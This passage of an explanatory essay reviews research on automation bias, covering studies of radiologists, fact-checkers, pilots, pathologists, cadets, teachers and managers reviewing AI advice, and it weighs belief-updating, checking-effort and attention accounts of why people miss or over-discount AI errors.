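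If the explanation is right, showing a prediction to a professional is often the worst way to use it. The researchers calculate that a hospital would do best to leave most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see the AI's prediction. Moehring told Krass (2025), in *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings–and How to Fix Them*, that developers could also train tools to focus on information that people are not already using.

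### Fact-checkers who worked less and still overruled the AI

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025, revised August 2026) found underweighting with a different cause. They paid 1,501 people online to each judge whether 30 statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. Participants saw the language model GPT-4o's probability that a statement was true, which the researchers had adjusted so that, for example, about 70% of the statements marked 70% were true. Participants could search the web and earned 35 cents for each correct answer.

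Participants were right 73.5% of the time. Always following the AI would have made them right 73.3% of the time, but participants and the AI did well on different statements. When the AI's probability was 50%, participants were right 62% of the time, well above chance. When it was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better to follow the AI. They could see the AI's probability, so they must have given it too little weight relative to their own opinion.

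Participants also worked less when the AI showed high confidence, spending about 40% less time on a statement marked 100% than on one marked 50%. People can underweight a tool's advice and still check it less when its confidence is high, because deciding whether to look something up and deciding what to believe are separate steps. Someone may skip the search because the screen shows 95%, then answer "false" anyway on a hunch.

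The main problem was overconfidence. Of the statements that participants called definitely false, 29% were true. The researchers estimate that correcting people's overconfidence in their own information would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting their neglect of the AI would have raised it by only 0.1 points. When the researchers fitted the formula used for the radiologists to the fact-checkers' data, the weight was 0.8 on the AI and 1.6 on people's own information.

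Both groups meet the definition of automation neglect, because b is less than d in each, but the remedies would differ. Radiologists gave the AI about a quarter of the weight it deserved, so better evidence of its accuracy might help them. The fact-checkers already gave it most of the weight it deserved and mainly needed to rely less on their own judgment. The paper suggests that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs do the reverse. This remains a guess, because each group was studied in only one experiment and their tasks differed.

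Unlike the radiologists, the fact-checkers benefited from the AI. In a second round with new participants, accuracy was 72.3% with the AI's probability and 68.9% without it. A plausible reason, based on the belief-updating model, is that the fact-checkers' own judgements were only weakly correlated with the AI's (0.20 for false statements and 0.13 for true ones), so they had little evidence to count twice.

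### When checking is worth the effort

In the belief-updating model, people already have their own information and only need to combine it with the AI's. A reviewer often has to go and get that information, by counting a patient's breaths or opening the document behind a summary. The checking-effort account treats this as a purchase. A reviewer who considers only her own costs and benefits will check an output only if

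error rate × chance of finding the error × loss borne > cost of checking

The loss borne is what the reviewer herself suffers from a missed error, such as blame or rework, and it may be far less than what the patient suffers.

Under this rule, a more accurate tool can lead to more unnoticed errors. Suppose two tools each produce 1,000 outputs. Tool A makes 100 errors and reviewers catch 90% of them, so 10 get through. Tool B makes only 20 errors, but reviewers catch 20% of them, so 16 get through.

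These catch rates could come from the same reviewers. Suppose a check finds 90% of errors and a missed error costs the reviewer $100. Checking an output is then worth 0.1 × 0.9 × $100 = $9 to her for tool A and $1.80 for tool B. If every check takes less than $9 worth of time and effort, she checks all of tool A's outputs. If only two in nine checks take less than $1.80 worth, she checks about 222 of tool B's outputs and catches 4 of its 20 errors.

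She skips the other 778 checks because they aren't worth it to her, though they would have caught 14 more errors. If a missed error costs the patient $1,000, each skipped check would have been worth an average of $18 to the patient.

Which tool lets more errors through depends on how steeply checking declines as errors become rarer. Tool B lets more through than tool A only if reviewers catch fewer than half of tool B's errors. If tool B erred fewer than 10 times in 1,000, it would let fewer errors through than tool A even if nobody checked its output.

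The fact-checking study supports only half of the argument. Participants made less effort when the AI was confident, and showing them its probability lowered three measures of effort by 9% to 11%. But the quality of their own information hardly fell. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky estimate that the share of statements people would have judged correctly without the AI's help fell by 0.1 percentage points overall, which is indistinguishable from zero, and by 2.7 points where the AI's probability was below 25%. The loss of effort also did not outweigh the benefit of better advice. Participants were right about 64% of the time when the AI's probability was 57%, and about 79% when it was 81%.

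However, nobody in that experiment worked with a tool that was nearly always right, like tool B. GPT-4o was wrong about more than a quarter of the statements, and participants learned the right answer after each one, which few reviewers do at work. A newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol with web search, disagreed with the reference answers on 13.6% of statements, and when the researchers examined 20 of these disagreements, they attributed 12 to wrong or ambiguous reference answers. They predict that people would reach 83.0% accuracy with this model's help, but this assumes that people would respond to a given probability as they did with GPT-4o.

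Other evidence is mixed. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky cite a 2022 study by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which more precise AI advice cut effort by nearly 40%, and people were more accurate overall with less precise advice. Tools A and B follow the same pattern. The radiologists, by contrast, took 4% longer when they had the AI's predictions. Some of them could win a $120 bonus for accuracy, which should have encouraged checking, but the bonus did not significantly change the AI's effect. The radiologist results are weak evidence against the rule, because the X-ray was already on the screen and there was little else to check.

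### Attention

The psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey gave a different explanation in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, a 2010 review of research largely on cockpits and control rooms. They argued that people have limited attention and tend to shift it away from a reliable tool when other tasks compete for it, often without deciding to. The habit grows stronger while nothing visibly goes wrong, and an obvious failure can break it. Someone in this state may skip a check, or look at the contradicting information without taking it in. They found the problem in both experts and novices, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it.

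The three accounts explain the triage nurse's mistake differently and lead to different predictions. In the belief-updating model, she noticed that the woman was breathing fast but gave this too little weight relative to the tool's level 4 rating. In the checking-effort account, she decided that counting breaths was not worth a minute when the tool is nearly always right. In the attention account, she looked at the woman while thinking about the six people waiting, and did not notice the fast breathing.

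| Account | If the tool becomes more accurate | If missed errors cost the reviewer more | If the reviewer has more to do at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief updating | Decisions usually improve, unless the tool mostly repeats what people know | Same beliefs, but people may act at a different probability | No direct prediction |
| Checking effort | People check less, and more errors may get through | People check more | People check less, because their time costs more |
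| Attention | People monitor less | Little change, since the lapse is not a choice | People monitor much less |

Penalties for missed errors are the clearest way to tell the checking-effort account from the attention account. A hospital that disciplined nurses for missed emergencies should see them count breaths more often if they are weighing the effort of checking against the risk of a miss, and should see little improvement if their attention is overstretched. Researchers can also record what people look at. A reviewer who never opens the source document fits either account, but one who opens it, reads the relevant line and still approves the error fits the attention account better. The checking-effort account allows for some failed checks, but it doesn't explain why they would become more common when the reviewer is busy.

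The radiologists and fact-checkers had no second task competing for their attention, and the researchers did not plant errors for them to find. Other experiments test the accounts more directly, either by giving people wrong advice as they read mammograms or make other diagnoses, or by varying the effort needed to correct an output.

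## Experiments in which the AI advice is wrong

To learn how people respond to wrong advice, researchers usually give them a series of cases, plant errors in some of the advice, and compare how often people decide correctly.

The measured effect of wrong advice depends on what it is compared with. Suppose nurses choose the right triage level for 75% of patients on their own, 90% with correct advice and 50% with wrong advice. Wrong advice then lowers accuracy by 40 percentage points compared with correct advice, but by 25 points compared with no advice. Only the second figure measures how much worse nurses do on those patients than they would have without the tool. Some researchers ask people to decide alone first, then count how many correct answers those people abandon after seeing wrong advice.

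### Students in a flight simulator

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* in 1999. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) described it as the first direct comparison of cockpit tasks with and without a computer's help.

The 80 students in the experiment each flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes, using a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target. While doing this, they had to press the correct button whenever a gauge went into the red or their aircraft passed a marker on a map. Half of the students had a computer aid that announced these events and told them which button to press. The researchers warned these students that the aid could be wrong but said that the gauges and the map were always correct.

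The flights contained 100 events. The aid gave no message about six of them and a wrong instruction at six others. Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it gave no message about (omission errors), while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Students with the aid also followed 65% of the wrong instructions (commission errors), even though the instruments contradicted them. Nearly a quarter of these students followed all six, and only one student followed none.

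The 3% miss rate understates the unaided students' errors, because the researchers counted an event as missed only if a student pressed nothing, not if the student pressed the wrong button. According to Skitka, the unaided students responded correctly to only 82% of the other 88 events.

Students performed better overall with the aid, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with about 84 for students without it. Those with the aid gave 11 more correct responses on the 88 events where it was right and 6 fewer on the 12 where it was wrong. If students had behaved the same way with a less reliable aid, it would have lowered their overall performance if it was wrong on more than about one event in five.

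Participants followed two-thirds of the aid's wrong instructions even though they underestimated its accuracy. On average they guessed that about 82% of its instructions were correct, when the true figure was 94%. This does not fit well with the idea that automation bias comes from thinking too highly of a machine. It fits better with the attention account, because tracking with the joystick needed constant attention and looking away to check a gauge would have made it worse. The result also fits the checking-effort account.

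Professional pilots made the same kind of mistake in simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, according to Aviation Today. The warning system gave a false warning of an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that the cockpit had five other indicators of a fire, but nearly all the pilots shut down the engine. In a questionnaire afterwards, they said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

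### Wrong advice on medical images

In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues tried a similar design with mammograms, producing what Sánchez calls the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias in diagnosis. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast finding looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category. The radiologists believed a new AI product had made the suggestions, but no such product existed and the researchers had supplied them. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

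When the AI's suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience chose the right category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists chose the right category 19.8% of the time, moderately experienced ones 24.8% and very experienced ones 45.5%.

These drops are very large, but they compare wrong advice with correct advice. The gap of up to 60 points therefore includes both the harm from wrong advice and the help that correct advice gives a radiologist who would have struggled with the mammogram alone. The radiologists did not simply copy the AI, since they chose a different category about a fifth of the time even when it suggested the correct one.

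*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a smaller study, tested the same nine readers with and without AI. They checked 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery. In some scans, the AI falsely flagged a harmless variation in a blood vessel. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers rated them as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the AI.

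Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, also found that wrong advice affected less experienced doctors most. They gave 20 radiology residents (doctors training as radiologists) 15 invented breast cases, written by ChatGPT and checked by two radiologists. Each case came with an AI estimate of the risk of cancer and a sentence interpreting it. They made two versions of each case, one with a sensible estimate and one with an estimate 33 to 80 percentage points away from it. Each resident saw only one version of each case.

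Residents in their first three years recommended the right next step, such as a biopsy or a routine check in a year, in 77.3% of cases with a sensible estimate and in 45.3% with a misleading one. For cancers, their correct responses fell from 23 of 25 to 12 of 25. Accuracy hardly changed among residents in their fourth or fifth year, who had all completed a period of training in breast imaging.

| Task and measure | Comparison | Least experienced | Middle group | Most experienced |
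|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms, correct category | Correct advice → wrong advice | 79.7% → 19.8% | 81.3% → 24.8% | 82.3% → 45.5% |
| Brain scans, rated unremarkable | No AI → false flag | 63.3% → 23.3% | 60.0% → 46.7% | 63.3% → 63.3% |
| Written breast cases, correct next step | Sensible estimate → misleading one | 77.3% → 45.3% | (no such group) | 90.7% → 89.3% |

Experience helped in all three experiments, but years of practice cannot fully explain the results. The advanced residents were still trainees, yet they resisted wrong advice far better than the very experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment. A likely reason is that the residents' task was easier. The written cases described the findings in words, so a resident who knew the rules could see that a 10% risk did not fit the description. Choosing a category from a mammogram leaves more room for doubt, and people who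 doubt their own reading have more reason to rely on advice.

The residents' confidence ratings support this. They rated each AI estimate from 1 to 5, and the median for misleading estimates was 1 among the advanced residents and 3 among the others, who had noticed fewer of the errors. The early-stage residents also had trouble with the cases themselves. Even with a sensible estimate, they put cancers in the right BI-RADS group only 44% of the time.

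All three experiments gave people a wrong suggestion, but a tool can also mislead by failing to flag something. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten readers from England's breast-screening programme read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. The median reader found 39% of the cancers that the AI failed to mark when using the prompts, compared with 71% without them. The students in the flight simulator made the same kind of omission error, and these readers were doing their normal job. However, the study had only ten readers, and the researchers had deliberately filled the set with cases that the AI got wrong.

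### Doctors using language models

A mammogram tool produces a category or a mark on an image, while a language model produces a diagnosis with reasons, and to check that diagnosis, a doctor may have to work through the whole case again.

A 2025 randomized trial in Pakistan tested how doctors handle errors in AI advice. Its 44 physicians had all completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI. They worked through six written cases and could choose to consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. One group received the model's suggestions unaltered, while the other received suggestions in which the researchers had planted serious clinical errors in three of the six cases. Sánchez reports that the group given the errors reasoned less accurately.

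The trial shows that wrong suggestions could still mislead these physicians after 20 hours of training. It cannot show whether the training helped, because everyone had taken it. The design may also understate the harm from wrong suggestions. Three of the six cases were the same for both groups, so averaging scores over all six would shrink any difference between the groups, and physicians who never opened a suggestion could not be misled by it. However, doctors at work can also ignore a chatbot, so making the advice optional is realistic.

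In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients voiced by a language model. An AI assistant listened to every consultation and suggested diagnoses, but the doctors saw its suggestions only in some consultations, chosen at random. The researchers did not plant errors in the suggestions.

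The hidden suggestions provide a baseline that most of these experiments lack. When the assistant was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis agreed with its suggestion 55.8% of the time if they could see it and 38.8% of the time if they could not. Much of what looked like obedience therefore arose because the same symptoms misled both the doctors and the assistant. The remaining 17-point difference was not statistically significant, so it could be due to automation bias or chance.

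Overall, doctors who saw the assistant's suggestions had the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations, compared with 62.3% without them. The researchers had chosen difficult cases, and the doctors in both conditions had agreed not to look anything up, which probably made the assistant look more helpful than it would be in a real clinic. One of the three authors works for the company that makes the assistant.

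Doctors can also fail to benefit from a model that is usually right. In a trial of GPT-4 by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians scored a median of 76% on difficult written cases with the model and 74% without it. The model alone scored 92%, so the physicians were not accepting all of its advice.

### Correct judgments that people abandoned

Pathologists often have to estimate what share of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells, because a genetic test on a sample with too few of them may miss a mutation. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, had 28 pathology experts make this estimate for 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. More than half of the experts had over 15 years of experience. The AI was a working model that made real errors. The researchers had trained it on one collection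 of breast cancer images and then also used it on images from other collections, where it often miscounted.

The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% tumour cells as the reference answer, because one common method of DNA sequencing requires that percentage. In 67 of the 560 assessments with AI, an expert switched to the AI's side of the threshold. The AI was right in 29 of these cases and wrong in 38, so experts abandoned a correct judgment in 7% of all assessments with AI.

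So the AI made more of these yes-or-no judgments wrong than it corrected, although it made the experts' percentages more accurate on average. Without a time limit, their estimates were 13.6 points from the reference answer when they worked alone and 11.7 points with the AI. Both results can be true because most improvements did not move an estimate across the 25% line. An expert who moves from 40% to 55% when the truth is 60% has a better estimate but makes the same decision about whether to run the test.

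The 7% measures something different from the much higher mammogram results. It is a share of all 560 assessments, including many in which the expert could not have abandoned a correct judgment because the first answer was wrong or the AI was right. If, for example, only 140 assessments had offered that chance, the 38 cases would be 27% of them. The 7% may also be too high as a measure of the AI's influence. Nobody repeated the task without the AI, so some experts may have switched from a right answer to a wrong one simply because they saw a difficult image differently the second time.

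The experts had ten seconds per image for half of the set. They abandoned 19 correct judgments with the countdown and 19 without it, although the attention account predicts that people monitor a tool less when they are busy. Their errors in those cases averaged 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it, but with 19 varied cases on each side, the difference could easily be chance. Across all the images, however, the experts moved closer to the AI's figure when time was short. A countdown is only a rough test of the attention account because the experts had no competing task.

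### Where the 26% comes from

Papers on automation bias often state that wrong advice from clinical software raises the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. The figure comes from a meta-analysis, which statistically pools earlier studies. Rosbach and colleagues attribute it to a 2017 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera on how hard automated advice is to verify, while other papers attribute it to a 2012 review by Kate Goddard, Abdul Roudsari and Jeremy Wyatt. The 2012 review is the more likely source because its stated subject was how often automation bias occurs.

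The 26% increase is relative. If doctors decide wrongly in 20 of 100 cases without advice, a 26% increase means that they decide wrongly in about 25 of 100 when the advice is wrong, not 46. It also does not mean that doctors follow 26% of the wrong advice they receive.

The software behind the 26% figure is also old. The 2012 review found that people abandoned correct judgments for wrong advice in 6% to 11% of cases, and Rosbach and colleagues list five of the studies it used for this finding, dated from 1999 to 2006. Most of them involved choices such as whether to prescribe a drug, with no images to interpret. The 26% is reasonable evidence that wrong advice from the software of that time did harm, but it is a poor predictor of the effect of wrong advice from a chatbot or from software that reads mammograms.

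### West Point cadets and the public

Some armies now use AI to help identify targets, and an officer who accepts a wrong identification may order an attack on the wrong people. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public from nine countries. The members of the public were all 25 or younger and had attended university.

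Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received a recommendation from what they believed was either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendation was correct or wrong at random, and in some rounds there was none. The main comparison covers the five easier rounds, in which anyone could check the advice against the picture.

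Cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of the easier rounds with AI advice, and the public in 9.0%. These percentages include rounds where the advice was correct, so nobody could have made this mistake in them. In rounds with wrong advice, an estimated 8.3% of cadets' answers and 18.2% of the public's followed it, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

The cadets were also much better at the task. They identified 77% of the aircraft in the practice rounds, while the public identified 52%, barely better than chance. Someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice, even if it is wrong. The gap in how the two groups responded to the advice remained after adjusting for practice scores, but five rounds give only a crude measure of skill. The cadets also took part in 2025 and the public in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. Kahn and colleagues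 think military training explains the difference, but acknowledge that their study cannot prove it.

According to the paper, the cadets were also no more willing than the public to take correct advice, rejecting it in 44.4% of the rounds, compared with 45.1% for the public. If so, whatever protected the cadets from wrong advice did not help them recognise good advice.

This second finding is less reliable than the first. The paper describes the analysis as covering rounds in which the AI contradicted a participant's first answer, but the cadets' total of 516 rounds is close to the 524 expected if every easier round with AI advice counted. In many of those rounds, the AI must have agreed with the cadet. The researchers defined rejecting correct advice as not switching answers, but a cadet whose correct first answer was confirmed by the AI had no reason to switch. Many of these apparent rejections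 may therefore be cases of agreement.

The experiment also raises the question of whether automation bias has much to do with automation, since cadets changed their answers about as often for a human analyst as for an AI. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice harmed physicians' diagnoses to a similar extent whether it was attributed to an AI or to a human expert. People may find it difficult to disregard advice once they have seen it, whatever its source.

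### Experts, online workers and realistic conditions

Critics argue that many of these experiments study the wrong people. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) sorted the studies in their review, *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, by participants and task. They counted nine that found automation bias and four that did not.

Five of the studies that found automation bias used workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for small payments. They did tasks unrelated to their lives, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Two more studies recruited people with relevant expertise, such as medical students, but gave them unfamiliar work, such as labelling medical articles by topic. Three had experts do the kind of task they normally do, and found much weaker evidence of the bias. (These groups add up to ten, not the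 nine given in the review, so the review contains a counting error.) All four studies that found no automation bias also had experts do the kind of task they normally do.

Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that people who earn money by finishing quickly and have no stake in the answer accept the AI's answer because it saves effort. This is plausible, and the checking-effort account predicts it for people who lose nothing from an error. The fact-checkers in Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky's experiment also worked online for pay, but they earned money for each correct answer and gave the AI too little weight.

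However, counting studies for and against is a weak method, because a small study can easily miss a real effect. The mammogram and eye-tracking experiments are also hard to reconcile with the idea that experts are safe in their own field, since wrong or missing advice made people who read breast images for a living much less accurate. The 227-radiologist experiment is evidence for the other side, because professionals gave real AI predictions too little weight on average. Expertise seems to reduce the danger but not remove it, and the size of the reduction seems to vary greatly from task to task.

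The experts in these experiments were not treating patients, so a wrong BI-RADS category would not harm anyone or lead to a lawsuit. A radiologist at work has more reason to be careful, and she can look up earlier scans or ask a colleague. But she also has a long list of other patients and has seen the tool be right hundreds of times. An experiment lasting an afternoon cannot reproduce either condition.

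The error rate in these experiments is also unrealistically high. The advice was wrong for 30% of the mammograms in the main set and for half of the residents' breast cases. With fewer errors, researchers would have to recruit far more people, but the total harm from a tool depends on how often it is wrong as well as on how people react. If wrong advice lowers accuracy by 60 points, a tool that is wrong in 30% of cases adds 18 mistakes per 100 cases, while one that is wrong in 2% adds 1.2. These figures don't subtract the mistakes that correct advice prevents.

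Rare errors may be harder to catch, though. Kahn and colleagues cite Lyell and Coiera's finding that people make more errors of this kind with a tool that is consistently accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Participants who see bad advice in half of their cases have good reason to become suspicious. People may therefore follow a larger share of the wrong advice they get at work than in an experiment, even if they get much less of it.

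Planted errors can also be easier to spot than real ones. A researcher who moves a risk estimate by 40 points may create a contradiction that a competent reader could notice. The family doctors' agreement with advice they never saw suggests that real tools often go wrong on cases that people also find difficult. Errors on such cases are harder to catch, but they do less additional harm because many people would have made the same mistake without the tool.

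Written cases also limit what participants can observe. The residents in the breast-imaging study never saw an image, and the physicians in Pakistan never met a patient. The triage nurse could see the woman breathing fast, but someone reading a written case would know this only if the case included it. However, a written case makes some errors easier to catch because it puts all the relevant facts on one page, whereas the woman's medical history was in another hospital's records.

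## Experiments on labels and the effort of checking

Experiments with planted errors show how often people follow wrong advice, but most cannot show whether people follow it because it comes from an AI. Researchers can test this by showing everyone the same wrong output and changing only its stated author. If people correct the error less often when the output is labeled as an AI's than when it is labeled as a colleague's, the label must be the cause. Researchers can also keep the stated author the same and vary how much work a correction takes.

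Comparing labels provides little information about how many errors reviewers miss in total. If reviewers miss 60% of errors under both labels, the label has no effect, but most of the errors still go unnoticed.

### Teachers and a wrong mark

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 teachers in Greece to mark a student's exercise in their own subject. Each teacher saw a suggested mark of 5 out of 10, randomly labelled as coming from either a colleague or an AI grading system. A list with the exercise showed which of the student's five answers were correct. About half the teachers saw four correct answers, so the fair mark was 8 and the suggested 5 was too harsh. The others saw one correct answer, so the fair mark was 2 and the suggested 5 was too lenient.

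The researchers measured how far each teacher's own mark was from the fair one. A teacher who kept the suggested 5 was off by 3 points in either case. When the suggestion was too harsh, teachers' marks were off by 1.39 points on average if it came from a colleague and 1.59 points if it came from the AI.

That is an unadjusted difference of 0.20 points, or 14%, between the two groups. The published figure of 22% comes from a regression that adjusts for the teachers' subject, county, age, experience and other characteristics. It estimates the difference at 0.30 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.50. The unadjusted difference lies inside this interval, so the two figures don't conflict.

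When the suggestion was too lenient, teachers' final marks were 1.93 points from the fair mark if the suggestion was labelled as a colleague's and 1.81 points if it was labelled as AI. This difference was not significant, but its interval runs from −0.63 to 0.41, so the AI label could have changed marks as much as it did when the suggestion was too harsh, in either direction. A combined analysis gives better evidence that the direction of the error matters, because the label's effect differed significantly between harsh and lenient suggestions.

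The AI label added 0.2 to 0.3 points to a gap that was already 1.39 points under a colleague's label, so most of the uncorrected error did not come from the AI label. The experiment had no group that marked the exercise without a suggestion, so the 1.39 points are hard to interpret. Some of the gap may come from the suggested 5, and some from teachers who don't mark by counting correct answers. In comments at the end of the survey, several teachers wrote that they also consider illness, learning difficulties or a child's family circumstances.

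After giving their mark, the teachers rated whoever had suggested the 5 on ability, responsibility, fairness, intentions and how understandable the reasoning was. Goulas and colleagues used these ratings in a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through something in between. For ability, the analysis multiplies the label's effect on the ability rating by the rating's effect on the gap. For harsh marks the product was 0.218 points, or 73% of the label's total effect. The figure for responsibility was 47%. (The percentages add up to more than 100 because the researchers analysed each rating separately and the ratings overlap.)

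In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou explained the result by saying, "When it's being strict, people read that as competence." On this account, teachers trust AI when it is strict but doubt it when it is generous.

The mediation result behind this explanation requires teachers to have rated the AI's ability higher than the colleague's when the mark was harsh, and the paper reports that they did. But elsewhere it also reports that teachers rated the colleague's ability higher in both cases, by a smaller margin when the mark was harsh. Unless the statistical adjustments reversed the comparison, one of these statements must be wrong. The order of the questions also matters, because a teacher who has just left a 5 unchanged has a reason to say the grader was competent. Goulas and colleagues themselves call the mediation evidence suggestive.

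The AI label's estimated effect on harsh marks was largest among humanities teachers (0.53 points), teachers who rated their technical skills highly (0.49), those younger than 51 (0.46) and those with a master's degree or doctorate (0.44). The effect was small and not significant in the opposite groups, such as older teachers and those who taught science or mathematics. *AI blind spot* presents this as one of the study's most striking findings. The paper makes a weaker claim, because the intervals for some of these groups overlap, including those for younger and older teachers. The experiment is only weak evidence that early adopters of AI are worse at checking it.

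Monash University's headline, *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*, goes well beyond the result. Teachers in the study rated the AI lower than a human colleague on most qualities and were no more likely to follow its lenient marks than the colleague's.

### Managers and an "AI employee"

Some companies now present AI agents, programs that can act as well as answer questions, as members of staff. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), an executive at a logistics company describes one such agent, which has its own job description and performance targets. The researchers surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance. Of these, 23% said their organisation listed AI agents on its organisation or workflow charts, and 31% said its leaders presented AI as an employee or teammate. A research firm recruited the managers from a panel of experts,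 so the percentages may not hold for companies in general.

About a week later, 857 of the managers took part in an experiment. They had 20 minutes to review up to five documents with planted errors. Human-resources managers reviewed job descriptions, and finance managers reviewed budget reports. One group read that they had drafted the documents with an AI tool. Another read that the author was ALEX-3, an "AI employee" who had reported to them for six months and appeared on their department's organisation chart. The third group read that the author was Alex, a human employee with the same position on the chart.

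The March 2026 draft of the paper, marked as preliminary, found no significant average effect of the "AI employee" label on any of its main outcomes. Managers caught about 41% of the errors regardless of the stated author, so they also missed more than half of the errors in documents they believed a person had written.

The label may have had little effect partly because many managers forgot it or never took it in. When asked afterwards who had drafted the documents, 76% of the group with the AI tool answered correctly, as did about 74% of those with the human employee and 89% of those with the AI employee.

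The result that attracted attention concerns only managers whose firms already list AI agents on their organization charts. Their score for finding errors, called F1, was 16% lower with the "AI employee" label than with the "AI tool" label. F1 combines the share of errors a manager caught with the share of the manager's flags that marked real errors. The share of errors caught fell from 37% to about 30%, a relative drop of 19%. These managers did no worse with the human employee's documents than with the AI tool's, so the word "employee" alone does not explain the drop.

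Wiles and colleagues argue that the label matters where it is credible. Managers whose firms have AI agents on their organization charts can take ALEX-3 seriously, while others may treat the name as a gimmick. At firms with agents on their charts, the "AI employee" label also shifted about 9 percentage points of responsibility for the documents away from the manager, mostly to the AI system. One manager told the researchers that a mistake by an AI was "not on you as a human, it's on the technology". Under the checking-effort rule, a manager who expects less blame for an error has less reason to look for it.

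This explanation fits the data but rests on a small group. If 23% of the 713 managers with an error score came from such firms, there were only about 55 for each label. Firms also chose whether to put AI on their charts, and those that did were larger and more enthusiastic about AI. Wiles and colleagues checked whether firm size, being in the technology industry or daily use of AI produced the same pattern, and none did, which makes the explanation more plausible. But they do not say in the draft whether they had planned the split by organisation chart before they saw the results.

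In the same firms, managers with the "AI employee" label were also more likely to ask for a second reviewer, by 22 percentage points from a base of 50%. The researchers rewarded managers for asking if they had caught fewer than half of the errors and penalised them for asking if they had caught more. Most managers had caught fewer than half, so asking was usually right, and those with the label made the right choice more often. The draft describes their requests as relying on other people's checks in place of their own. These managers did check less well, but they seem to have been more willing to get help, which could limit the damage if the second reviewer reads carefully.

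Confluence (2026), a newsletter, noted in July that the New York Times had drawn on this research in an article about AI agents as employees. Krass writes in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* that the experiment found the practice creates as many problems as it solves. The March draft cannot support that comparison, because it did not measure what firms gain from their agents. It also found little effect on checking among the large majority of managers, whose firms had no agents on their charts.

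### Real and synthetic faces

In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026) used a simpler task to test the effect of the label. They showed 295 people 80 faces, half photographs of real people and half computer-generated, and asked which were real. Each face came with a prediction. Some participants were told the predictions came from an AI, and others were told they came from people. Half of the predictions were wrong.

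Participants agreed with the AI's predictions for 48.4 of the 80 faces and with the human predictions for 46.9. They classified 66% of the faces correctly with the AI's predictions and 67% with the human ones. Neither difference was significant, although an experiment of this size could have missed a small effect.

The predictions influenced people, whatever their source. Across both groups, participants judged 76% of the faces correctly when the prediction was correct and 57% when it was wrong. Their overall accuracy was 66%, and Pearson and colleagues found no significant difference between this and the 67% from an earlier study in which people had no predictions. If 67% is the right baseline, correct predictions raised accuracy about as much as wrong ones lowered it, and the two effects cancelled out because half of the predictions were wrong. However, they also report that people in the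 earlier study got 71% to 73% of these particular faces right on average. Against that baseline, the predictions lowered accuracy overall.

### When a correction takes more work

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people online to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The label was the same for everyone. Each participant saw ten tables of greenhouse-gas emissions, each with a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI." (Scope 3 covers indirect emissions, for example from suppliers and business travel.) The researchers had written the statements themselves and planted the errors.

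Participants could accept a figure with one click. Half of them could also reject it with one click, while the other half had to find the correct figure in the table and type it in. Survey researchers know that such a design can affect answers, since people learn to answer "no" if answering "yes" brings up further questions.

In *Bias in the Loop*, participants who had to type a correction rejected fewer figures, both wrong and correct. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66% for the other group, but after adjustment for other factors it was about the same in both groups. The abstract of the 2026 journal version mentions that these participants missed more errors, but not that they rejected fewer correct figures.

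Whether the typing requirement did harm depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. Suppose it raises the share of errors people miss by 2.5 percentage points and lowers the share of correct figures they reject by 8 points. (These numbers are invented but would produce the observed gain of two points in accuracy.) With a tool that makes 50 errors in 1,000 outputs, people would miss about one more error and raise 76 fewer false alarms. An office that checks emissions figures might welcome this change, but a hospital might not.

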